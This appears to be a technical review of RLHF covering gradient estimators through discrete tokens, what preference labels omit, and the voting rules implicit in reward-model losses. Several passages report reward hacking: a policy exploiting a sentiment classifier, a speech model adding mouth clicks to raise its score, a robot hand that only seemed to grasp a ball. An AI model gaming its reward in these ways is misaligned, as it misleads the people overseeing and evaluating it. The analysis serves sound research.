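where y_hard is the chosen word, y_soft is the blend, and stop() marks a quantity that backpropagation treats as a constant. The bracket is zero in value but not in slope. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the trick as replacing the missing derivative of the sampling step with the identity, which biases the result. According to Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, the plain form of the trick is correct on average if the reward is a linear function of its input, and a refinement called ReinMax extends this to quadratic functions. He and Wu's own method can match polynomials of any chosen degree, but they found that a higher degree sometimes adds so much noise that it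 does not help. In general, as *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) notes, nobody has shown that straight-through estimates are unbiased for the gradient of any objective at all.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, show that a straight-through gradient has the same form as a score-function gradient but covers every word in the vocabulary instead of only the one the policy sampled. No one has scored the other words in that position, so the method estimates their rewards by extending a straight line from the sampled word along the reward model's slope. This estimate reduces the number of samples needed but also introduces bias.

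A developer can use Gumbel noise without taking gradients of the reward. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains a model that reasons in blended words, but it treats the noise as the model's action and rewards it with a single number, as GRPO would.

### The same scores with different slopes

The two-word example shows how large the bias can be. Let z = 1 stand for A and z = 0 for B, so that the half-and-half blend is z = 0.5, and let a surrogate f assign a score to every z in between. The true gradient of the expected score is

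p(1 − p) · (f(1) − f(0))

and depends only on the scores of the two real words. Backpropagating through the blend gives p(1 − p) · f′(p) instead, where f′ is the slope of f.

If f(z) = z, the slope is 1 and the result is 0.25, which is correct. If instead f(z) = z + 0.3 sin(2πz), the surrogate still gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, because the sine is zero at both ends. At the halfway point, however, its slope is 1 − 0.6π, or about −0.88, so the gradient is −0.22. Training would make B more likely, even though the surrogate scores A higher.

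| Average gradient | f(z) = z | f(z) = z + 0.3 sin(2πz) | f(z) = z − 0.3 sin(2πz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function estimator | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slope at the half-and-half blend | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.72 |
| Straight-through, slope at the sampled word | 0.25 | 0.72 | −0.22 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Straight-through estimation gets the direction right for the surrogate on which the blend fails, but wrong for its mirror image. Gumbel-softmax averages the slope over many blends, so the wave partly cancels out and the sign stays right in all three cases. If the wave were twice as high, the Gumbel-softmax gradient would turn negative too. The two middle rows have no variance because both samples give the same number. A gradient with no variance can therefore point the wrong way, and averaging more samples would not correct it.

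The surrogates in the table would pass any test that uses real words. The labels behind a reward model constrain its scores on real text, but they don't directly constrain its slope at a word or its scores between words. Gourevitch and colleagues treat the choice of function as part of the problem, because two functions can agree on every discrete output and still have different gradients.

Unlike arbitrary curves, real reward models have been trained on many thousands of texts, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Their slopes may therefore still be informative, but this has to be tested.

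### GRADE

Nel's GRADE tests this question directly for language models. The task was to continue an IMDB movie review from its first sentence or two, in up to 64 tokens, so that it sounded positive. The policy was Qwen3-4B, with a small set of added weights to train. The reward model had the same architecture, plus a classifier trained on 5,000 reviews to tell positive from negative, which it did with over 90% accuracy. Nel trained the policy in four ways, each for 250 steps with 16 samples per step, and then scored its continuations of 25,000 reviews not used in training.

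| Method | Uses the reward's slope | Test reward | Spread of gradients | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through | Yes | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | No | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| GRADE without straight-through | Yes | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| PPO | No | 0.510 | – | 1.5 hours |

The best version scored 50% higher than PPO, which Nel attributes to steadier gradients. Nel reports that these gradients varied over 14 times less than those of REINFORCE. That ratio compares standard deviations, although Nel calls it variance.

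The plain version complicates this explanation. It also backpropagated from the reward, yet its gradients varied more than a thousand times as much as REINFORCE's, and it earned less reward. Nel gives a proof sketch that, under mild conditions, Gumbel-softmax gradients never have higher variance than REINFORCE's, so either those conditions fail in a real language model or the sketch is wrong. The temperature was also still high, at about 1.8, because training stopped after 250 steps of a schedule that would have lowered it from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000.

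The small spread of the straight-through version is also hard to interpret, because a small gradient varies little in absolute terms even if its direction is noisy. AdamW, the optimizer in all four runs, rescales gradients by their recent size, so the noise relative to that size matters more than the raw spread.

A more serious problem is that the test reward comes from the same reward model that the policies were trained to optimize. The results on held-out reviews show that the improvement carries over to new prompts, but nobody read the continuations, so the results cannot show that the text became more positive to a reader. A policy that had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would score just as well.

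The KL divergence from the starting model also reached about 10 to 12 for the straight-through version but stayed near zero for REINFORCE, so the comparison is largely between a model that changed a lot and one that hardly changed. Nel gives no score for the untrained model, so we can't tell how much either improved. All the runs subtracted 0.1 times the KL from the reward. If the plotted KL is the quantity in that penalty, the straight-through version's penalty was between 1.0 and 1.2, more than the entire reward of 0.763, and REINFORCE would have done better on the objective that Nel set for both.

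REINFORCE may have needed larger steps or more of them. All four methods used the same learning rate, and REINFORCE took half as long per step as GRADE, so an equal time budget would have given it 500 steps. Such choices mattered in experiments by Singh and colleagues, where a method that scored each stage of a solution led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates but trailed it by 7.8 points after equal training time. Another method had a real but small advantage over ordinary GRPO, which came within half a point of it when they doubled the initial learning rate. Nel's significance tests do not address the effect of these choices, because they compare rewards from the last fifth of training, not repeated runs.

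Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, ran the kind of human check that GRADE lacks, asking 20 Mandarin speakers to rate emotional speech on a five-point scale. One of the systems was DiffRO, which backpropagates from a reward model through Gumbel-softmax. DiffRO's speech scored higher for emotion than speech from a model that had only learned from examples (3.65 against 3.52), but lower for naturalness (3.61 against 3.72), though the margins of error for naturalness overlap. Still, Wang and colleagues found that the policy had gone wrong by learning to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the reward model's score. They did not train a score-only method against the same reward model, so the reward model's flaws alone could explain the clicks.

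### Do ordinary updates already contain a slope?

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that the two kinds of training are more similar than they appear. GRPO gives every word of an answer the same credit and has no *critic*, a second network that predicts future reward partway through an answer. Classical theory predicts that such a method would struggle with long answers, yet it works well. They explain this by arguing that backpropagation through the policy already carries an approximate *value gradient*, how much expected future reward would change with a small change in the model's internal state.

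Asadulaev and colleagues start with continuous outputs. If the policy chooses a value and noise shifts it, the score-function and pathwise estimators agree on average, as they did for the pixel. They then turn to the transformer, the architecture of most language models. At each position, a transformer draws on its internal states at earlier positions through a smooth operation called attention. During ordinary training, credit for later words flows back to earlier states along these connections, but not through the sampled words.

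Asadulaev and colleagues bound the missing part by C · √(H / log K), where H is the entropy of the next-word probabilities, K is the vocabulary size and C is a constant that depends on the model. If log K is 11, the 62–38 split between "safe" and "unsafe" gives 0.25 C, and a 99–1 split gives 0.07 C. Trained language models usually put nearly all the probability on one next word, so the missing part should usually be small. But a policy that always gives the same answer has little to learn from, since its samples all earn the same reward. They therefore predict that reinforcement learning helps most where a model has both a usable signal and better answers it can reach.

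Asadulaev and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 snapshots of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, taken at different points in its initial training. The task was to copy one of the letters A to D, and the reward was the probability that the model gave to the right letter. A score built from the theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from 10 to 30 GRPO updates. This is moderate support for the prediction, in a setting they call partly toy-like. They chose a reward with a gradient so they could measure the value gradient exactly, but a unit test or a rater doesn't provide one.

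The hypothesis concerns the slope of the policy's *expected* reward, which exists even where the reward itself jumps. So even if the hypothesis holds for realistic tasks, it does not mean that GRPO follows the slope of the reward model. In the two-word example, the reward is either 0 or 1, but its expected value is p, which varies smoothly with θ. This helps explain why pass-or-fail tests can train a model so well. The surrogate's behavior between words still does not affect the update, so GRPO would make the same update for all three surrogates in the table.

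### What the reward's slope buys

Two recent methods make more limited use of the slope, and they give better evidence than GRADE that it contains useful information. In *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote eight tokens to connect the beginning and end of a story, and a frozen copy of the model scored how probable the result was. One backward pass through the scorer estimated how every possible one-token swap would change the score. The algorithm then scored the most promising swaps exactly and kept those that beat the original. Before any training, random swaps left the best score in a group unchanged. Swaps that ranked high on the slope did better than any other selection, provided the algorithm first excluded tokens to which the policy assigned very low probability.

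Renard and colleagues compared training with these swaps to ordinary GRPO, using five runs of each and eight exact scores per step. With the swaps, the best of eight samples was consistently better and the outputs stayed more varied. The average reward was about the same, with GRPO sometimes slightly ahead. The swaps also required an extra backward pass, and the comparison did not equalize running time. The slope therefore helped the model find good answers it would otherwise have missed, without improving the typical answer.

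Hu and colleagues use the slope to divide credit among the words in an answer. The exact score still determines whether GRPO makes the answer more or less likely, and the slope determines which words change most. Across four setups with two model families, this beat giving every word equal credit, both on the training reward and on three outside benchmarks. In both methods, a wrong slope wastes some effort, but it cannot make training favor a low-scoring answer.

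When the slope is accurate, it reduces the noise that comes from giving 64 words a single number, so the policy needs fewer samples. However, using the slope requires access to the reward model's weights, a largely shared vocabulary and more memory, and it makes each step slower. It also improves only the optimization, not the reward model itself. If the reward model scores a reassuring wrong answer above a careful right one, a score-function method with enough samples will train the policy to give the wrong answer, and a perfectly accurate slope will do so sooner.

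Using the reward model's gradient reduces the number of samples needed from the policy, but it doesn't reduce human work, because people have to make just as many comparisons to train the reward model. A score-function method can also do without the reward model and take its scores directly from a rater or a test, which no pathwise method can do.

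## What does a preference label leave out?

Whichever estimator trains the policy, the reward model learns about people only from their recorded choices. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a label recording a choice between A and B carries at most one *bit*, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Labels carry less when the choice is predictable, averaging 0.84 bits if 73% of raters pick A.

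A ranking carries more information than a single comparison. An InstructGPT labeler who ranked nine answers chose among 362,880 possible orders, which comes to 18.5 bits. That is about half a bit for each of the 36 pairs, because the results for many pairs follow from the others. Even if all of the roughly 33,000 prompts had nine answers, the rankings would fit in 76 kilobytes.

In the ibuprofen example, the label "A beat B" could omit any of the following:

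| Missing from the label | Example |
|---|---|
| The reason | The rater liked A's cautious tone and knew nothing about kidneys |
| The strength | Avoiding kidney damage counts as one win, and so does avoiding a spelling mistake |
| The conditions | The rater would have picked the shorter B if a pharmacist had asked |
| The doubt | The rater found the answers equally good and picked A because it came first |
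| Personal taste or public good | The rater finds warnings tedious but thinks the public needs them |
| The unmet wish | The rater wanted the name of a safer painkiller, which neither answer gave |

### Recovering strength from repeated choices

In principle, developers can recover the strength of a preference by counting many choices, since the Bradley-Terry model converts a 73% majority into a one-point gap in reward. This conversion assumes that the noise in people's choices follows a logistic distribution, while the older Thurstone model assumes a normal distribution. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 99.9% prefer C to D, the second gap is 6.9 times the first under Bradley-Terry but 5.0 times under Thurstone, and these two percentages are not enough to tell which model is right.

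A bigger problem is that near-unanimous preferences don't show how much better the chosen answer is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares removing an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone prefers the better answer in both cases, so Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements the same difference in reward. The frequency of a choice measures how easily people can tell which answer is better, which may be easy even when the improvement is trivial.

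Bradley-Terry also requires the gaps between scores to add up. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. Real choices can go in a circle, which no set of scores can fit. For example, a rater who cares about accuracy, clarity and brevity, and who picks whichever answer wins on two of the three, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that logistic scores fit if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources, such as a good generator and a bad one. The score of an answer is then log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are its probabilities under the two sources. When no scores fit, training tends toward the logistic model closest to the data, giving the most weight to the pairs that developers compared most often.

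The choice of pairs can therefore change the ranking. Suppose 73% of choices favor answer A over B, 73% favor B over C, and 73% favor C over A. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. If developers compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, A scores 0.42 points above C, and C scores 0.42 above B. These scores predict that 60% of choices will favor A over C, but only 27% do.

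Real datasets typically have just one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so we can't count how often annotators prefer one option to the other. The reward model has to pool pairs it treats as similar instead.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can always find the model a developer likes best from noise-free comparisons alone. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers can agree on which answers are better but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model, and one of them doesn't get the model they prefer. The proof does not cover noisy labels, from which Bradley-Terry could recover the strengths of preferences if its assumption held.

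Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these hypothetical judgments, and the labelers reported that each sample took 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. The amounts clustered more tightly than a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This evidence is weak because Bradley-Terry describes how repeated judgments of one pair vary, and their distribution combines judgments of many different pairs.

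The training results are more persuasive. In a small test with two models that differed on only three prompts, labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts labelers would pay selected that model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. In ordinary chatbot training, both methods favored the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but the gap widened to 56.7% and 52.8% when the researchers weighted each case by the amount a labeler would pay. Training on plain choices did better on differences of style, at 66.7% compared with 55.6%. Using the amounts shifted training toward the cases people cared about and made results somewhat worse on others.

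### Doubt that looks like a preference

When raters split evenly between answers A and B, they may all be guessing, half may firmly prefer A and the other half B, or they may all think neither is better and pick one only because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that developers cannot distinguish these cases using anonymous forced choices, however many labels they collect.

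Asking the same person twice separates firm opinions from guesses. Two different raters disagree half the time in all three cases, but one rater asked twice disagrees with themselves half the time when guessing and never when firm. In general,

D(different raters) − D(same rater) = τ/2

where D is the chance that two labels disagree and τ measures lasting differences between people, from 0 to 1 for an evenly split question. An option to abstain then shows how many raters had no preference. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, each question had 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 of each extra kind, so in practice developers could do this only for a small sample of questions. Raters who remember their first answer would also look firmer than they are. The 2017 and InstructGPT datasets lack even the abstentions, because their developers left out declined pairs or ties.

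Some raters may have no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording and context. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the study's data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some close votes would flip by chance if any raters were removed, but average ratings also moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

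### What people ask for in their own words

Open-ended questions let people give reasons, conditions and wishes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), a study presented in June, analyzed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave and what it should avoid. One researcher coded every answer against a list of about 50 values.

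Truthfulness was requested by 49% of respondents, and no other value reached 25%. Those who explained what they meant by truth meant different things, including reliable sources, expert consensus, a presentation of all sides, and facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. People also wanted opposite things. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behavior, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, some of them calling the restrictions censorship.

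Pairwise labels could have captured part of this. Someone who wants sources can pick the answer that cites them, and the pattern would emerge over many pairs. But if the same answer has good sources and presents all sides, the choice does not show which the person wanted. To find out, developers would need pairs in which one answer follows the experts and the other gives equal space to their critics.

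Many respondents attached conditions, such as no abusive language "unless expressly requested". Binary comparisons can capture a condition like this because each label belongs to a prompt. A rater can prefer the polite answer when the question is ordinary and the rude one when the prompt asks for rudeness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's conclusion that binary comparisons cannot capture such distinctions is therefore too strong. But a label does leave out conditions that the prompt does not mention, such as a child reading the answer. It also leaves out the difference between a dislike and a rule that something should *never* happen.

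Many people surveyed wanted the AI to admit when it does not know something. But if both answers on screen are confidently made up, the rater can only reward one of them. People's choices can even work against accuracy, the value they named most often. The researchers checked 50 of the survey's conversations with chatbots and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those responses contained errors, and in two instances the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

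These answers averaged 40 words and reflect what came to mind, so a respondent who left out truthfulness may still want it. The question also invited people to say how behavior should vary with context, which probably raised the number who did. The study trained no reward model, so it does not measure how much of these wishes a trained one would miss.

### What the rater believed

A label can also mislead because the evaluator misread what happened. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video gave positive feedback when the hand seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback according to what the evaluator thought they saw, so that the approval counts in favor of grasping the ball.

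They describe each output by a list of features. The rater has a hidden weight wᵢ for each feature, and

true value = Σ λᵢ wᵢ  rating = Σ εᵢ wᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly the feature is present and εᵢ is how strongly the rater believes it is. One of their examples concerns code. Suppose the hidden weights are −5 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity. The rater sees four samples and believes the following about them:

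| Sample | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 (in fact 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A developer who matches the ratings to the true features gets the last three weights right but infers a weight of 0 for vulnerabilities, as if they were harmless. A developer who knows what the rater believed recovers the same three weights, and can see that the ratings contain no information about the vulnerability weight, which could be −5 or +5.

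Lang and Forré call this remainder the *ambiguity*. A change dᵢ in the weights doesn't affect the ratings if Σ εᵢ dᵢ = 0 for every rated output, and the ambiguity is the set of differences Σ λᵢ dᵢ that such changes make to the true values. In this example, the ambiguity disappears if the rater also scores a valid sample whose vulnerability they do notice. That sample's rating is −2, which fixes the weight at −5. Sample 4 then causes no error, because the developer knows that the rater saw no vulnerability in it.

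All this requires knowing the features and the rater's beliefs about them, which Lang and Forré concede is unrealistic. They suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model to build a model of beliefs broad enough to include the rater's actual beliefs as a special case. The extra breadth cannot reduce the ambiguity and may increase it. They have not tested the idea experimentally. Their main analysis also assumes exact numerical ratings, which contain far more information than choices.

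### Why labels are thin, and what words can restore

Developers record little in each label partly because people compare more reliably than they score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks and 100 people per task. Some people gave numbers, which the researchers converted into comparisons, and others said which of two items had the higher number. Direct comparisons had fewer errors in every task. For distances between cities, 17% were wrong, against 46% of those derived from numbers. Comparing was also faster, though comparing two items takes one answer and scoring them takes two. The difference in errors was small for advertising taglines, probably the task closest to judging a chatbot's answer, where 29% of direct comparisons conflicted with each other, against 31% of the derived ones.

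Even when raters grade how strongly they prefer one item, discarding the grade can help. *When Less Is More* (2025) reports simulations in which using only the winner and loser recovered the true ranking better than using graded comparisons, especially when the grades were noisy. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the items are, and the training objective uses those distances. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers needed little extra time, which also suggests that raters can compare two items and say how strong their preference is in one sitting.

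Written criteria can restore some of the reasons behind a preference if raters make a separate choice on each criterion, which allows up to one bit per criterion. Criteria that appear only in the instructions don't restore these reasons. InstructGPT's labelers considered helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but their feedback went into a single reward. People also interpret criteria differently. When a second researcher coded a tenth of the PRISM answers with the same list of values, agreement with the first was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

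Free-text feedback can record more than a preference label, but Lambert notes that it is harder to collect and that developers seldom use it extensively. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes an easier option, in which a language model guesses raters' reasons from their choices. The guess may be plausible but differ from the rater's actual reason.

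Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) observe in *From Weights to Words* that a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but a standard preference model treats Brown's place in the alphabet as an equally likely reason. In the method they tested, a language model lists possible reasons for many choices and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. The preference model can use only these dimensions.

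About 450 people made 20 choices each between responses to moral dilemmas, and another 449 chose between movies. With the named dimensions, the model predicted held-out choices better than with ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. Not all of that gain came from meaningful names, because ten purely statistical directions did about as well for movies. In some groups, participants also corrected the model's guesses about their reasons:

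| Change in accuracy from participants' corrections | Dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping or deleting each guess | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Re-rating each guess on a five-level scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The corrections helped most when participants had made few choices, so they partly replaced additional labels. Participants preferred the summaries based on their corrections in all four cases, including the one where accuracy did not improve. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run the experiment on chatbot answers. Their dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between those answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and movies.

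People's explanations may also be wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 participants choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Explanations given after unnoticed swaps did not differ in length or timing from explanations of real choices, so neither measure would help a developer tell which reasons to trust.

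## What happens to disagreement when everyone is fitted with one score?

A reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of who is asking. Its labels come from many people, and developers usually pool them without identifying the labelers to the model. Social choice theory, which grew out of the study of voting, examines how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF largely sidesteps this question. Training still produces a single ranking, so the loss function must contain some rule for combining people's preferences.

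### The voting rule in the loss function

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little time, but students who need the grant may not find out how to pay for college.

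They prove that a reward model fitted to mixed raters ranks answers by *Borda count*, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative:

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of P(y preferred to z)

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in y's score cannot reduce the loss, which requires that

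Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. Ernst Zermelo published the same identity in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

The Borda count is an 18th-century voting rule with well-known weaknesses. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses between pairs accordingly. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda count is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although A wins every head-to-head contest. If C were removed, A would score highest, even if C were only a clumsier paraphrase of B. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-duplicates a particular risk with language models, which often phrase the same answer in many ways.

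Raters can also manipulate the result. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues show that, under their assumptions about people's preferences, nobody gains by lying if the model acts as a randomly chosen person would.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A would then come first, so a routine data-cleaning step can change which answer the policy learns to give.

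The Borda count favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. This is a prediction from the mathematics, and separating this effect from the other causes would require an experiment.

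The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. In a real reward model, one set of weights scores everything, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when scores are linear in a fixed set of features, the best fit can rank an answer below one that *every* rater likes less. Real reward models therefore follow the Borda count only approximately.

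### A small majority and a larger stake

Suppose that in the admissions example, answer A gives essay tips and answer B explains the grant. The table below shows how much each answer is worth to two groups of users, and how often each group would choose A if every person followed the Bradley-Terry model with their own values.

| Users | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
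| 60% | 2 | 0 | 88.1% |
| 40% | 0 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Average | 1.2 | 2.0 | 53.1% |

B has the higher average value, but A wins 53% of the pooled choices, so the reward model scores A 0.125 higher than B. If the starting policy produces each answer half the time and λ is 0.05, the optimal policy produces A about 92% of the time. The average value to users then falls from 1.60 before training to 1.26, even though the training worked as intended.

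How strongly the minority prefers B hardly affects the result, because they already choose B almost every time. If B were worth 50 to them instead of 5, its average value would rise to 20, but A's lead would shrink only from 0.125 to 0.114. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when many answers are ranked, the result depends on each answer's place in each person's own ranking, however large the gaps between places.

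Fitting the same labels more closely could not solve this. If every user valued A 0.125 more than B, the pooled choices would also split 53% to 47%, and A really would be the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns a fixed ranking from pooled comparisons, even unlimited ones, will rank the average utilities of some population wrongly. Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the S-shaped curve that turns differences in value into choice probabilities. If the curve were a straight line, pooled choices would reveal the average difference.

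They also report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the mix of preferences. Developers may already have this information. A typical InstructGPT contractor, for example, probably ranked answers to hundreds of prompts. But pooling the labels discards the record of which ones came from the same person.

The labels determine which answer the policy favors, and the strength of optimization determines by how much. With λ = 1 and the same even start, the policy would give A 53% of the time, exactly as often as people chose it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes changing the penalty so that the policy matches the reward model's preferences in this way, to prevent *preference collapse*, in which the policy drops minority opinions. The paper recommends matching only for questions without a single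 correct answer, because on questions such as arithmetic it would reproduce the raters' errors. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, adds that collapse disproportionately affects groups underrepresented in the data. Even with matching, however, A would still be more common than B, and the average value would be 1.58, slightly below where it started.

Average utility is a debatable standard. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes it as the right target for a reward model that serves a mixed population. But averaging requires comparing one person's utility of 5 with another's utility of 2, and in the paper's model those numbers reflect only how consistently each person chooses. A student who badly needs the grant but chooses inconsistently because she is distracted would seem to care little about it. The average also ignores how value is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an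 answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but an egalitarian would choose the first.

### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

The hidden context can also be the question raters were answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

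| Labels used | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model predicts helpfulness well, but it scores the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the tests. When a harmful answer does what the user asked, its helpfulness can raise the score more than its harm lowers it.

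They also trained models that predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the text explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the pooled set. The drop showed that something missing from the text affected the pooled labels, although the model had not been told what it was. When another version judged each answer by the low end of its spread, it favored the harmful answer in 13.4% of tests and agreed with raters about helpfulness 66.2% of the time, two points below the ordinary pooled model's rate.

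### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the outcome can get. They scale everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with differences in utility multiplied by β. A larger β means more consistent choices. The *distortion* of a training method is

distortion = best average utility of any allowed policy / average utility of the trained policy

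for the worst possible population, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If there is a limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy, only policies within that limit are allowed. In the essay-tips example, the trained policy earns 1.26, and a policy that moved equally far toward B would earn 1.94, a ratio of 1.54.

The results cover RLHF, direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model, and *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a policy to hold its own in comparisons against every other allowed policy. For large β, the bounds are:

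| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and β²/4 | At least exponential in β for some populations |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The figure given as "about β/2" is exactly (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

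The flattening that hid the students' stake in the grant makes some loss unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and every other answer very slightly. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50. Nothing in the data then distinguishes the special answer, although its average utility is up to β/2 times that of the others.

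RLHF and DPO can do much worse because they score answers partly through comparisons with third answers. Gölz and colleagues show this with three answers, a, b and c. With β = 10, the argument runs as follows:

1. One person in 1,000 values b at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. On average, a is worth about 0.1 and b is worth 0.001.
2. Developers compare a and b with c 10,000 times as often as with each other.
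3. Almost everyone chooses c. Still, b beats it in 0.105% of comparisons, thanks to the few people who love b, while a beats it in only 0.062%.
4. In direct comparisons, 73% of people choose a over b. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit all these results, so the fit sacrifices the rare direct comparisons and puts b above a.
5. The starting policy almost never gives c, and the KL limit prevents that from changing much. Training can still move probability between a and b, and it moves nearly all of it to b, which is worth about a hundredth as much as a.

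Nash learning avoids this problem by comparing the answers that allowed policies actually give, where a beats b directly. The general proof uses the same idea. The allowed policy with the highest average utility is one of the opponents, and the trained policy must win at least half its comparisons against that opponent. The trained policy's average utility can therefore be lower by at most a factor of about β/2.

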